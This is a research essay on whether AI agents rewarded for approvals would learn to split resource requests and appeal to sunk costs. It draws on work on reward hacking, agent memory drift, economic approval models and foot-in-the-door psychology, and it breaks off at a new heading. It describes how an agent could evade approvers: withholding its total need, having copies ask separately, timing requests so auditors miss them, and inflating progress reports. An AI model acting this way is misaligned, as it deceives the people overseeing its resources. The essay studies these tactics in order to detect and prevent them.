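# Whether AI Agents Trained on Approvals Would Learn to Ask for Resources in Small Steps

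## What incremental framing of resource requests is

Incremental framing means presenting a large need as a series of small requests, often with reminders of what the other side has already granted. People do this with budgets, research grants and company credit cards. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can now do it too, because they ask for computing time, money and access to systems. An agent often can't continue its task if a request is refused. Any process that favours agents for winning approval might therefore teach them to ask in whatever way makes approval most likely.

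Suppose an agent needs 100 units of compute for a job. Its approver, the person or AI system that grants or refuses requests, readily approves requests of up to 25 units and closely examines anything larger. The agent can ask once for 100 units or five times for 20. Both add up to 100 units, but the approver never closely examines the smaller requests. How much the agent gains by splitting the request depends on the odds of approval at each size and on exactly what earns it a reward.

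Two behaviours can occur in a case like this, together or separately. Splitting is dividing one need into several requests that the approver judges separately. A prior-investment appeal is an argument for a new grant based on resources already spent on the same work, such as "we have used 60 units, and stopping now would waste them." An agent can split without making an appeal by wording each request for 20 units as if it stood alone. It has some reason not to mention earlier grants, since doing so draws attention to the running total of everything the approver has granted so far. An agent can also appeal without splitting if it openly asks for 100 units, overruns, and then cites the 100 already spent to justify a request for 30 more.

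Splitting a request gets around a rule about the size of each request, while an appeal to past spending influences the approver's judgement. A manager who kept a running total would catch the splitting but might still be persuaded by the appeal. The amount already spent is not by itself a reason to approve more, but past spending sometimes belongs in a request. If 80 units have produced most of a result and 20 more would finish it, the manager should know that.

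Asking in stages can also be honest and good practice, since a manager may want to see a pilot before paying for the rest. It is misleading unless the agent's first request discloses the total it expects to need. For example, an agent that expects to need 100 units could honestly say, "I expect to need 100 units, please release 20 for a pilot." It would be misleading to request the 20 without mentioning the 100, or to give the total as 40.

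The US Army makes a similar distinction for its purchase cards. Its acquisition rule on *Split Purchases* prohibits breaking up a known requirement to stay under a purchase limit, so a cardholder who knows the total from the start may not spread it over several weeks or several merchants. But a cardholder who receives a $6,000 request on Monday and a $5,000 request from the same customer on Wednesday may place two orders with one vendor, because the second request did not exist on Monday. The rule also covers splitting a purchase among several cardholders under one supervisor. The same concern applies to AI, where an agent may be able to start copies of itself and have each one ask for a share.

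The Army's rule is stricter than the disclosure test, since it bans the split even if the cardholder discloses it. Both share a weakness, because someone who never works out the total can't know or disclose it. Training could conceivably favour agents that never write an estimate down, so an approver who wants to apply the test probably has to require an estimate with the first request.

Undisclosed splitting, in which an agent withholds the total it expects to need, would be one case of a broader risk in organisations that run several AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent may have a strategic interest in improving its own metrics at the expense of the organisation's results, and that agents may deceive, for example by withholding information.

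### How a reward changes what a model does

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. The program repeats this many times, and nobody has to tell the model what made an attempt good.

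Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the result of each update follows the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that an observer can see in the model's output, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is a score for how strongly an output shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's outputs, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. Let $s$ be 1 when the agent splits a request and 0 otherwise. If the agent splits requests in 10% of attempts and an update makes splitting 1.5 times as likely, the rate rises to 15% and the covariance is 0.05. If the agent never splits requests, $s$ is always 0, so the covariance is 0 whatever the reward.

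The equation has no term for what the designers meant to reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions also changed during training, an effect they call hitchhiking, and the equation tracked the change closely. Splitting resource requests could likewise become more common even if the developer doesn't reward approval. If agents that split their requests get more compute, and agents with more compute finish more tasks, then rewarding finished tasks would also make splitting more common.

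Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a harmless case. OpenAI built a scoring model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, but the scoring model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention them excessively. Other cases involve plain cheating, at rates that vary widely with the model and the task. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available and recorded exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%, whereas Rogero cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on one set of coding tasks. Splitting a resource request into small steps would count as reward hacking if the designers wanted requests that state the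 real need but the reward depended only on approvals.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the later rewards it leads to, so a first request for 20 units can earn credit for making the next four more likely to be approved. Myopic training credits each action only with its immediate reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate single-step reward hacking, where one bad action scores well by itself, from multi-step reward hacking, where the reward requires at least two steps together. Splitting a request could be either. It is single-step if every approval earns its own reward, and multi-step if the reward comes only when the agent has all 100 units, because the five requests then work as one plan.

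### The behaviour has to turn up first

The zero in the Price equation is a real constraint because training can only reinforce what the model produces during training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the AI safety research group Geodesic, analyzes a simple learner that chooses between an honest strategy, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a hack that always works. The size of each update depends on how much better than average an action scores, multiplied by how often the learner tries it. When both strategies start out equally likely, the hack wins. When the hack starts out rare, the learner picks up the honest strategy first and drifts to the hack only after enough further training. On this account, a model that almost never splits its requests might look honest through a good deal of training and then start splitting them more often.

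Experience with real models loosely fits this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for some. EleutherAI suspects this is partly because the models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from the earlier text-prediction stage. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) cites growing evidence that current methods mostly make models more reliable at what they can already do with modest probability. Researchers disagree about whether very long training runs go beyond that.

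A model can learn this behaviour in at least three ways. It can find it by chance. It can also reason its way to it, and *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes recent models that think about how they will be evaluated and then deliberately choose the hack. Finally, people can introduce it. *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, an article in The Decoder, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about manipulating rewards before training it on real programming tasks.

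Splitting a request is probably much easier to stumble on than a coding exploit, because the agent only has to ask for less, without making any technical discovery. Any agent that is unsure how much it needs will sometimes start small.

### Four routes from approvals to behaviour

In the route described so far, a developer scores an agent's requests by whether the approver granted them, then updates the agent's weights by training on the scores. In the closest existing work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used thumbs-up ratings from simulated users and found that models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible to manipulation. They argue that any system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence whoever gives the reward.

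Prompt optimisation changes a model's written instructions and not its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies a version in which one model works under a set of instructions while a second model reads the transcripts and scores and proposes a rewrite. Rewrites that score better go into the pool for further rounds. When the reward had a loophole, the winning instructions often described it in plain English, and they did so more reliably than models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in their written reasoning. Most of the runs explicitly told the second model to look for loopholes, which must have helped, although the advantage seems to hold without that. An agent that learned to split its requests through prompt optimisation might well end up with a readable instruction to keep each request under 25.

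Stored memory can change an agent's behaviour faster than either, because one lucky outcome may be enough. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) followed a simulated customer service agent that kept notes on past cases. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. A separate test gave seven leading models hand-written memories of what had scored well before. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had scored well over the one that served the user or the business. None of the models did this without the memories. Telling them to treat the memories as reference material and decide for themselves lowered the average rate only from 71.8% to 51.4%. An agent requesting compute could keep a similar note, recording that a request for 100 units was refused and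 a request for 20 was granted.

The last route doesn't require any single agent to learn. An organisation that tries out a dozen agents and keeps the ones whose requests succeed is selecting among them, so the Price equation applies again, with $\omega$ now standing for how much the organisation expands or cuts back each kind of agent. Removing the worst offender may not undo the effect. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on how agents respond to one another, reward hacking can persist in a group after the agent that introduced it has left.

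### A rival explanation, and the missing experiment

An agent might split its requests even without approval training. Language models learn from human text, which includes many phased budgets, pilot projects and tips on getting an expensive idea past a cautious boss. A model could copy the tactic from that text or work it out during a task. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models on allocation problems where each participant submits a ranking of preferences. Under rules that reward honesty, the models mostly reported truthfully. Under the Boston mechanism, which participants can game, they misreported, and an exploratory analysis judged this strategic when they had full information. They also misreported under another gameable rule, but often to their own disadvantage. So if a deployed agent splits its requests, that alone is weak evidence that approvals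 taught it to.

Only a training experiment with a comparison group could settle whether training on approvals teaches an agent to split its resource requests. A search in December 2026 found no experiment that trains an agent on approval of its requests and measures whether it splits them. Two papers from 2026 come close. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* applies reinforcement learning to the system that accepts or rejects requests, but the requester does not learn. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* studies agents that overstate their confidence when confidence determines who gets limited attention or computation. Those agents game the allocator by exaggerating within a single report rather than by splitting a request.

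In the experiment, researchers would give an agent tasks whose true resource needs they know, including some well above the size at which the approver starts to scrutinize requests closely. They would train one copy with a reward for approvals, a second on the same tasks with a reward that ignores approvals, and a third with a reward for approvals from an approver that judges the running total, so that splitting a request gains nothing. Before and after training, they would measure how often each copy splits a need into several requests, whether it discloses the expected total in the first request, and how often it cites past spending to justify more. The choice of starting model matters because measuring whether a reward encourages a hack may require a model that does not already use it, as Biddulph's post *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* points out.

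If undisclosed splitting rose in the first copy and stayed flat in the other two, that would show that training on approvals teaches it, at least for that model and that approver. If it rose in all three, that would suggest a cause other than approval, such as a habit from human text that any training brings out. If it rose in none, that would be evidence against the worry only if the first copy had made some split requests during training, because otherwise the reward would have had nothing to reinforce.

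## When rewards for approval favour splitting a request

Whether a reward favours splitting depends mainly on how the chance of approval changes with the size of a request. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that an approver who ignores earlier requests grants a request for $x$ units. An agent that needs $R$ units can ask for all of them at once or make $n$ requests for $R/n$ units each.

Suppose the reward is the number of units the approver grants. One request earns $R\,p(R)$ on average. The $n$ smaller requests together earn

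$$n\cdot\frac{R}{n}\,p\!\left(\frac{R}{n}\right)=R\,p\!\left(\frac{R}{n}\right)$$

If approvers grant small requests at least as readily as large ones, $p(R/n)$ is at least $p(R)$, and the agent never earns less on average by splitting a request. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which needs 100 units, faces an approver that always grants requests of up to 25 units and grants larger ones with probability 0.2 (called the threshold approver below). The agent earns 20 units on average from one request for 100, and 100 units from five requests for 20.

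The result depends on the agent being free to keep asking after a refusal. If the agent must stop after one refusal, splitting can earn less than a single large request. Suppose an approver grants half of all requests, whatever their size. A single request for 100 earns 50 on average, but five requests for 20 earn only about 19 in total, because the agent reaches the fifth request only one time in sixteen.

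An approver can have good reasons to be stricter with large requests. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) analyzes an agent who chooses which project to propose to a principal, who can approve or reject it. The principal should approve any project that pays the principal enough. For the weakest projects, the best rule lowers the chance of approval as the agent's own payoff rises, which discourages the agent from hiding projects that would serve the principal better. If the agent's payoff grows with the size of the grant, the chance of approval $p$ falls with size under this rule, at least for weak projects.

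He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, reach a related result for an agent who always wants a larger investment than the principal does. The principal doesn't know how often different circumstances will arise and wants to limit the worst loss. The best rule always offers a low default amount, always excludes a range just above it, and sometimes offers a higher range with random limits. If the principal's ideal amount lies between 0 and 1 and the agent always wants 0.5 more, the default is about 0.41 and the agent can choose nothing between that and about 0.59. Because of this gap, the agent leaves the default only when circumstances justify a large increase. This agent chooses only once, but if it could take the default twice and add the amounts, it would have about 0.82 without ever having to choose a large increase.

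### A cost for each request

Each request may take the agent time or effort, such as waiting for an answer or writing a justification. If this is equivalent to losing $c$ units per request, then splitting $R$ units into $n$ equal requests gives an expected net gain of $R\,p(R/n)-cn$, and further splitting eventually reduces that gain. Suppose an approver grants a request for $x$ units with probability $p(x)=e^{-x/50}$, which is 13.5% for 100 units and 67% for 20 units. An agent that needs 100 units then does best with five requests if $c=5$ and with three if $c=10$.

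With the threshold approver, a small penalty for each request changes how the agent splits a large one. Four requests for 25 bring in as much as five for 20 and incur a smaller total penalty, so the agent asks for amounts right up to the limit. An auditor can look for the resulting bunching, an excess of requests just below the size at which stricter review begins.

It is harder to stop the splitting altogether. The cost has to be high enough to make several requests worse than one, but low enough to leave the one request worth making. Both are possible only if a single large request is worth more on average than a single small one:

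$$R\,p(R) > \frac{R}{n}\,p\!\left(\frac{R}{n}\right)\quad\text{for every } n>1$$

The threshold approver fails this test, since a request for 100 units is worth 20 on average and a request for 25 is worth 25. Any fee high enough to deter the agent from splitting its request would also deter it from making the honest request for 100. A fee works much better when large requests already have a good chance of approval. If the approver grants 100 units with probability 0.8 and 50 units with probability 0.9, any fee between 10 and 80 units makes the single request the best choice.

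*On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting* (Laux 2005) gives another argument for making requests burdensome. When a division manager must make a personally burdensome effort before approval, the manager has a reason to find out how good the project is, and the effort helps reveal that information. The firm has to weigh this benefit against making good use of the information once the manager has it. It isn't obvious what would be burdensome for an AI agent. Having to write a long justification deters the agent only if the reward subtracts something for the length or the delay.

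### When only the finished project counts

If the agent is rewarded only when the project is finished, partial funding is worth nothing to it. An agent that splits a request for $R$ into $n$ equal parts then needs the approver to grant every part. If the approver decides each one independently, and grants a request of size $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the chance that it grants them all is $p(R/n)^n$. This can easily be lower than $p(R)$, the chance that it grants a single request for the full amount.

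Logarithms make the comparison simpler. Let $h(x)=-\ln p(x)$ and call it the approver's resistance to a request for $x$ units. Resistance is zero for a request that always passes and grows as the odds get worse. Multiplying chances is the same as adding resistances, so splitting wins when

$$n\,h\!\left(\frac{R}{n}\right) < h(R)$$

Splitting works better when the approver's resistance per unit is lower for smaller requests. The threshold approver's resistance is 0 for a 20-unit request and 1.61 for a 100-unit request, so splitting the 100 units into five equal requests raises the chance of full funding from 20% to 100%.

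With the exponential approver, splitting a request doesn't change the chance of full funding. Resistance to a request of size $x$ is $x/50$, which comes to 2 for one request of 100 and to $5\times 0.4=2$ for five requests of 20, so the agent has a 13.5% chance either way. A small fixed risk of refusal on each request favours asking once. If the approver also turns down a tenth of all requests for reasons unrelated to size, the single request succeeds 12.2% of the time, while all five smaller requests succeed only 8.0% of the time.

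Splitting a request can work better than asking once if each approval makes the next more likely. Suppose each approval cuts the exponential approver's resistance to the next request by a quarter. The five requests then pass with chances of about 67%, 74%, 80%, 84% and 88%, and the agent gets all 100 units about 29.5% of the time, more than twice as often as by asking once. If each approval instead raised resistance by a quarter, because the approver was growing wary, the agent would get all 100 units less than 4% of the time. The quarter is an invented number, and only experiments can show whether one approval makes the next more or less likely, and by how much.

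Splitting also has an advantage if the agent can resubmit a refused request and the approver decides afresh each time. Getting 100 units from the exponential approver takes an average of 7.4 attempts if the agent asks for all 100 at once, but 5.4 if it asks for 50 at a time.

### An approver who judges the running total

An approver can also judge whether the agent should have the total amount. Suppose the threshold approver keeps a running total and considers everything beyond the first 25 units in a single review. The agent's first request for 20 units passes. Its second would bring the total to 40, so the approver considers the remaining 80 units together and grants them with probability 0.2. The chance of full funding falls from 100% to 20%, the same as for a single request for the full amount.

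But the agent keeps its first 20 units whatever happens, so it can expect $20+0.2\times 80=36$ units, compared with 20 from asking openly for 100. If the reward counts units, splitting still earns more, though its advantage is much smaller than before. The approver can remove this advantage by treating the open request the same way, releasing 25 units at once and reviewing the other 75. Asking openly then yields 40 units on average, and no way of splitting yields more.

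Using a single review matters. If the approver reviewed each of the last four requests separately, with a 0.2 chance of approving each, the agent would still expect 36 units, but its chance of full funding would drop to 0.16%. That would heavily penalise an agent that had disclosed its total and asked in stages for good reason.

A more general rule makes the chance of full funding independent of how the agent divides its need. Let $S_k$ be the running total if the approver grants the $k$-th request. The approver grants the first request with chance $p(S_1)$ and each later one with chance $p(S_k)/p(S_{k-1})$. The chance of getting everything is then

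$$p(S_1)\cdot\frac{p(S_2)}{p(S_1)}\cdots\frac{p(R)}{p(S_{n-1})}=p(R)$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. This also explains why the exponential approver is neutral. For that curve, the ratio $p(S_k)/p(S_{k-1})$ equals $p(x)$ for the latest request alone, so the approver acts just as if there were a running total without having to keep one. Any other curve requires a record.

The record helps only if the approver knows which requests belong together. Five copies of an agent, each asking for 20 units under its own name, would produce five running totals of 20, and none would reach the limit.

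### How the reward assigns credit

A developer could also give the agent one point per approval, whatever the amount. This shrinks requests even under myopic training, which ignores later rewards, because smaller requests are more likely to be approved. With the threshold approver, the agent has no reason to go below 25 units, where approval is already certain, but with the exponential approver a smaller request always has better odds. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a second incentive, since the agent can earn more points by making more requests. With the exponential approver, five requests for 20 units earn 3.35 points on average, while one request for 100 earns 0.135.

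Rewarding the agent for the amount approved in each request gives it reasons to ask for both more and less. Under myopic training, it does best by requesting the amount $x$ that maximises $x\,p(x)$. For the exponential approver that amount is 50 units, which earns 18.4 on average, while requests for 20 and for 100 both earn about 13.5. An agent that needs 100 units would therefore gradually learn to ask for half, again without planning to. For the threshold approver, the best amount depends on the need. A request for 25 units earns more on average than any other single request for less than 125, but an agent that needs 200 does better to ask for all of it, which earns 40 on average. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the same agent could collect all 200 units with eight requests for 25.

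Myopic training has the opposite effect when only a finished project earns a reward. A first request for 20 units earns nothing because it can't finish the project, whereas a request for all 100 has some chance of finishing it. The table gives the results for an agent that needs 100 units, faces the exponential approver, incurs no penalty per request and can keep asking after a refusal when partial grants count.

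| Reward | Credit spans all requests | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| One point per approval | Smallest possible requests | Smallest possible requests |
| Number of units granted | Smallest possible requests | Requests for 50 |
| Finished project only | No preference | One request for 100 |

An agent might also make an early request only to make a later one more likely to succeed. Suppose again that an approval cuts resistance to the next request by a quarter. If the agent asks for one unit, which the approver nearly always grants, and then for the other 99, it can expect about 23 units, compared with 13.5 from asking for 100 at once. Training rewards this tactic only if it carries credit from one request to the next. Under myopic training, the one-unit request earns only its own 0.98 units, and a larger request would earn more.

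Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point and also test it in experiments on other tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, whereas their myopic agent has an incentive to influence only the present ones. The myopic agent still has an incentive to win over whoever scores the present request, so an appeal to prior investment that works immediately would still be rewarded. The scores must also not depend on later outcomes. If a developer waits until the project is over and then scores the first request by how much money it eventually led to, the reward includes the later benefit again. Removing an incentive also doesn't remove a habit that the agent learned elsewhere.

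### Why past spending can persuade a careful approver

An approver who reasons correctly can still lose money to an agent that hides a project's total cost. Suppose a project costs 100 units and will be worth 70 when finished, but nothing until then. An approver who knew this at the start would refuse. The agent instead asks for 40 without disclosing the total, spends it, and reports that another 60 would finish the job. The 40 can't be recovered, so the approver should pay 60 for something worth 70. The project then loses 30 units, which is better than stopping and losing 40.

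In this example, the approver has a good reason to keep funding the project once the agent has spent more than 30 units, because the remaining cost is then less than 70. A firm policy against topping up unfinished projects would discourage an agent that is rewarded for finishing from splitting its request. But the approver would have a good reason to break the policy every time it applied, a problem economists call a soft budget constraint. The policy would also leave honest projects unfinished if they went over budget through bad luck, so having the agent disclose the expected total before the first grant looks like better protection.

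Here past spending matters only because it has reduced the remaining cost. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it's often rational to consider past spending for other reasons, including the information it carries, the decision-maker's reputation, and limits on money and time. This contradicts the usual lesson in economics that considering sunk costs (money that can't be recovered) is a fallacy.

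Their argument about information, which the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, concerns projects whose total cost nobody knows in advance. If a job is equally likely to cost any amount from 0 to 100 units, its expected cost at the start is 50. Once the agent has spent 40 without finishing, the total must lie between 40 and 100 and the expected remaining cost is 30, so past spending is a reason to continue. If the job instead costs either 20 or 200, an agent that has spent 40 without finishing has the expensive kind, with 160 still to spend, so past spending is a reason to stop. Past spending carries no information about the remaining cost only when the chance of finishing with the next unit stays constant however much the agent has spent. That case has the same exponential curve as the neutral approver.

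McAfee and colleagues add that a large loss can signal a highly variable project, and that the option to continue is often worth more when outcomes vary more. Time limits matter too, because a new project started late has less time to repay its start-up costs. So an approver can't dismiss every appeal to prior investment as a fallacy. An appeal is useful for its evidence about the remaining cost and the likely result. The amount already spent doesn't settle either, and as the two examples show, it can point in opposite directions.

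Forgetting gives an approver another reason to look at past spending. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) models an investor who pays to start a project and later decides whether to pay to finish it. An investor who remembers the project's expected value should ignore the starting cost, but one who has forgotten it can partly infer it from that cost, because someone once thought the project worth starting at that price. The investor can also represent an organisation in which a new manager can see the past expenses but not the original forecast.

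Suppose a finished project is worth either 40 or 100 units, with equal odds, and finishing it will cost either 20 or 75, also with equal odds. The approver knows the value at the start but not the finishing cost. If starting costs 5 units, both kinds of project are worth starting. If it costs 30, only the project worth 100 is. Later, the approver learns that finishing will cost 75 but has forgotten the project's value. If starting cost 5, the value averages 70, so the approver should stop. If starting cost 30, the higher sunk cost is a sound reason to continue, because the approver would only have started a project worth 100.

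The effect can also reverse. If high early costs tend to come with high later costs, a large sum already spent suggests a less profitable project. Baliga and Ely show that either effect can dominate. Both inferences depend on somebody having properly weighed the cost at the start, which splitting a request avoids. If nobody examined two requests for 20 units each, the 40 units spent are no evidence of what an earlier approver believed the project was worth, and an agent that appeals to the total is claiming credit for a review that never took place.

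### The value of staged funding, and its own incentives

An approver who refused all staged requests would lose something real, because staging creates an option to stop. Consider a project that costs 100 units and has a 30% chance of being worth 250 and is otherwise worthless. Paying for all of it at once loses 25 units on average. Now suppose a 20-unit pilot would reveal which kind of project it is. The approver pays for the pilot and spends the other 80 only after a good result, for an average gain of

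$$-20+0.3\times(250-80)=31$$

The improvement comes entirely from what the approver learns between payments, so five requests for 20 units with no new findings between them would bring no improvement. An approver could therefore ask what each stage will reveal, which result would end the project, and what the project will cost in total.

The party who wants the next payment often produces the evidence for it. Azarmsa and Cong (2019), in *Persuasion in Relationship Finance*, study a project with two rounds of funding, the first of which pays for experimentation, broadly defined to include early hiring. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, analyze a venture capitalist who may abandon a project between stages, which gives the entrepreneur a reason to make short-term results look better than they are. An agent that wanted its next 20 units would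 have a similar reason to exaggerate its progress in its report.

Cornelli and Yosha find that convertible securities, such as loans that the investor can exchange for shares, discourage entrepreneurs from inflating results. Inflated results make the investor more likely to keep funding the company, but also more likely to convert and take a large part of it from the entrepreneur. An AI agent has no shares to lose, so a developer would need to penalise inflated results in some other way, perhaps by scoring the finished job against the agent's own optimistic forecasts.

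*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) compares two rounds of short-term funding with long-term funding and finds that staging can either raise or lower total expected manipulation. It also finds that measures against fraud work better when they target behaviour in the first round. This is another reason to examine an agent's first resource request closely, since splitting is meant to make that request unremarkable.

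### Making small requests count against later ones

*Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) works out how a company should fund a manager who repeatedly asks for money. Investment projects arrive at random, and the manager learns of them as they arrive, but headquarters does not see when they arrive or how good they are. The manager gets a private benefit from every dollar spent and so wants to spend too much. Headquarters can pay to audit a project, or it can lower the manager's future spending limit when the manager spends today.

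Under certain conditions, the best scheme uses both methods. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and tops it up over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without an audit, and each one lowers the balance by its full cost. For a project that warrants spending above a set threshold, the manager can apply to headquarters. If an audit confirms the claim, headquarters pays the whole cost and deducts nothing from the account. If the audit contradicts it, the manager loses the entire balance.

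This removes the reward for splitting. In one of Malenko's numerical examples, the manager gets a private benefit of 0.25 per dollar spent. Five unaudited projects of 20 would give the manager 25 now but use up account money worth 25 later, for no net gain. A truthful application for 100 gives the manager 25 and uses up nothing. The model doesn't include splitting as a separate tactic, but the same reasoning applies. A manager does better to submit a large project whole if it deserves funding, and gains nothing by splitting a weak one.

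Many companies already use such a threshold. In a survey of 115 firms cited by Malenko, 97% required central approval above a formal size limit, and divisions made an estimated 40% of capital spending without that approval. On this analysis, a threshold without a spending account lets managers benefit from small requests without drawing down the funds available for later ones.

The scheme has drawbacks. Because the account is rigid, a manager with a low balance has to underfund or pass up some good small projects. Malenko's main result also assumes that audits are perfect. If a cheaper audit sometimes reveals nothing, the best scheme may require the manager to share the cost of a medium-sized project. An account can also encourage spending if the money expires. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, finds that the best rules let an agent carry over at least part of an unused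 budget and, in most cases, audit only sufficiently large spending.

A spending account deters a manager who cares about next month's balance, but myopic training gives an agent no credit for that balance, so the agent has no trained incentive to save it. Myopic training therefore removes the account's deterrent effect as well as the reward for making early requests to set up later ones. The account still works as a hard cap on how much the agent can spend without an audit. An agent that exists for only one task is in much the same position.

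### From favoured behaviour to learned behaviour

Training may not find the behaviour that earns the most in these calculations. With the threshold approver and a reward only for finished projects, one request for 100 succeeds 20% of the time, two requests for 50 succeed 4% of the time, and three equal requests succeed less than 1% of the time, but four requests for 25 always succeed. An agent that moved gradually from one request to two would do worse and probably move back. To find the four-way split, it would have to try it by chance or work it out by reasoning.

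Splitting is much easier to learn when the reward counts the units approved. If the agent asks for 25 units and then the remaining 75, instead of all 100 at once, its average rises from 20 units to 40. Separating off another 25 raises it to 60, and a complete split raises it to 100. Because each step increases the average reward, training can reinforce each one when it occurs. Two rewards that both favour a complete split could therefore differ greatly in how soon an agent learns to make one.

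These calculations all hold $p$ fixed, but an approver who has seen enough split requests will stop assuming that an agent asking for 20 units needs only 20. If half the agents that ask for 20 need 100 and the rest need 20, the average need is 60. A sensible approver would then examine these requests more closely, making approval harder to get for agents that need only 20. Splitting might earn less reward as it became more common, unless the approver never updates, as with a fixed AI model or a written rule.

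The curves are invented. The algebra doesn't determine the threshold approver's 0.2 or the 50 in the exponential, and a different curve can reverse the result when only finished projects count. Real approvers also may not decide each request independently. To measure a real approver's $p$, researchers would have to vary the size of a request while keeping its merits the same, and then vary what the approver had already granted.

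## Experiments on people asked in small steps

Psychologists have tested since the 1960s whether granting one request makes people more likely to grant the next. The best-known experiments come from Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without Pressure* (1966). In one, a caller telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about the household products they used. Three days later, the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. The figure was 33% for women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, and 28% for women whose first call had only described the organisation.

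In the second experiment, a visitor asked householders to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in the householders' front yards. Of those who had first been asked about the small sign, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of those who heard only the second request. Even a first favour on another subject, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful, raised agreement to nearly half.

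People are more likely to grant a large request after granting a small one, which is called the foot-in-the-door effect. In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, the visitor who made the large request was a stranger, so loyalty to the visitor who made the small one can't explain the effect. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

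Later research found a much weaker effect. When Beaman and colleagues combined the existing studies in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), nearly half showed no effect or the opposite effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), another meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.17 between the tactic and compliance, and calls this small even under optimal conditions. If half the people in an experiment comply, a correlation of 0.17 means that 58.5% comply when a small request comes first and 41.5% when it doesn't. Freedman and Fraser's two experiments had correlations of about 0.3 and 0.6.

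*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes an attempt to repeat the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. No other study has matched the size of the original effect.

These averages give a rough idea of how much one approval might help an agent get the next. The worked example of five 20-unit requests assumed that each approval cut the approver's resistance to the next request by a quarter. In an experiment where half of the people comply, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a cut of a quarter, and a correlation of 0.17 to a cut of about 39%. So a quarter is a plausible guess for people doing favours under good conditions. But the example assumes four such cuts in a row, and experiments on the tactic usually stop after the second request.

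### When a small first request backfires

Burger's review, *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999), attributes the mixed results to several processes that can work against each other. The tactic works better when people carry out the first favour and when the second request continues the first. It works less well when people are paid for the first favour, because they can then conclude that they helped for the money. It can also reduce compliance if people refuse the first request or feel pressured.

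The effect of a delay between requests depends on who makes the second one. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, had either the same person or a different one make the second request, either immediately or two days later. Compliance was higher than in a control group in every case except when the same person asked again immediately, when it was lower. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports that the delay made no difference on average, but this effect could easily disappear in an average over studies with different combinations of askers.

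An agent that gets 20 units and asks for another 20 a minute later is close to the combination that backfired. Waiting two days or having a copy of the agent make the second request would avoid it. An agent trained on approvals might learn either habit without knowing why it works. An auditor who looked only for bursts of requests would miss both.

Most of these experiments also follow a trivial favour with a much larger one, whereas an agent might split its need into equal parts. Dolinski's 2011 work on what he called the foot-in-the-face technique is closer to that case, because the two requests are about equally difficult. People who had granted the first request were more likely to grant the second if it came two or three days later, while those who had refused the first were more likely to grant the second if it came immediately. Compliance was between 63% and 68%, compared with around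 50% for the traditional techniques.

### Asking for too much first

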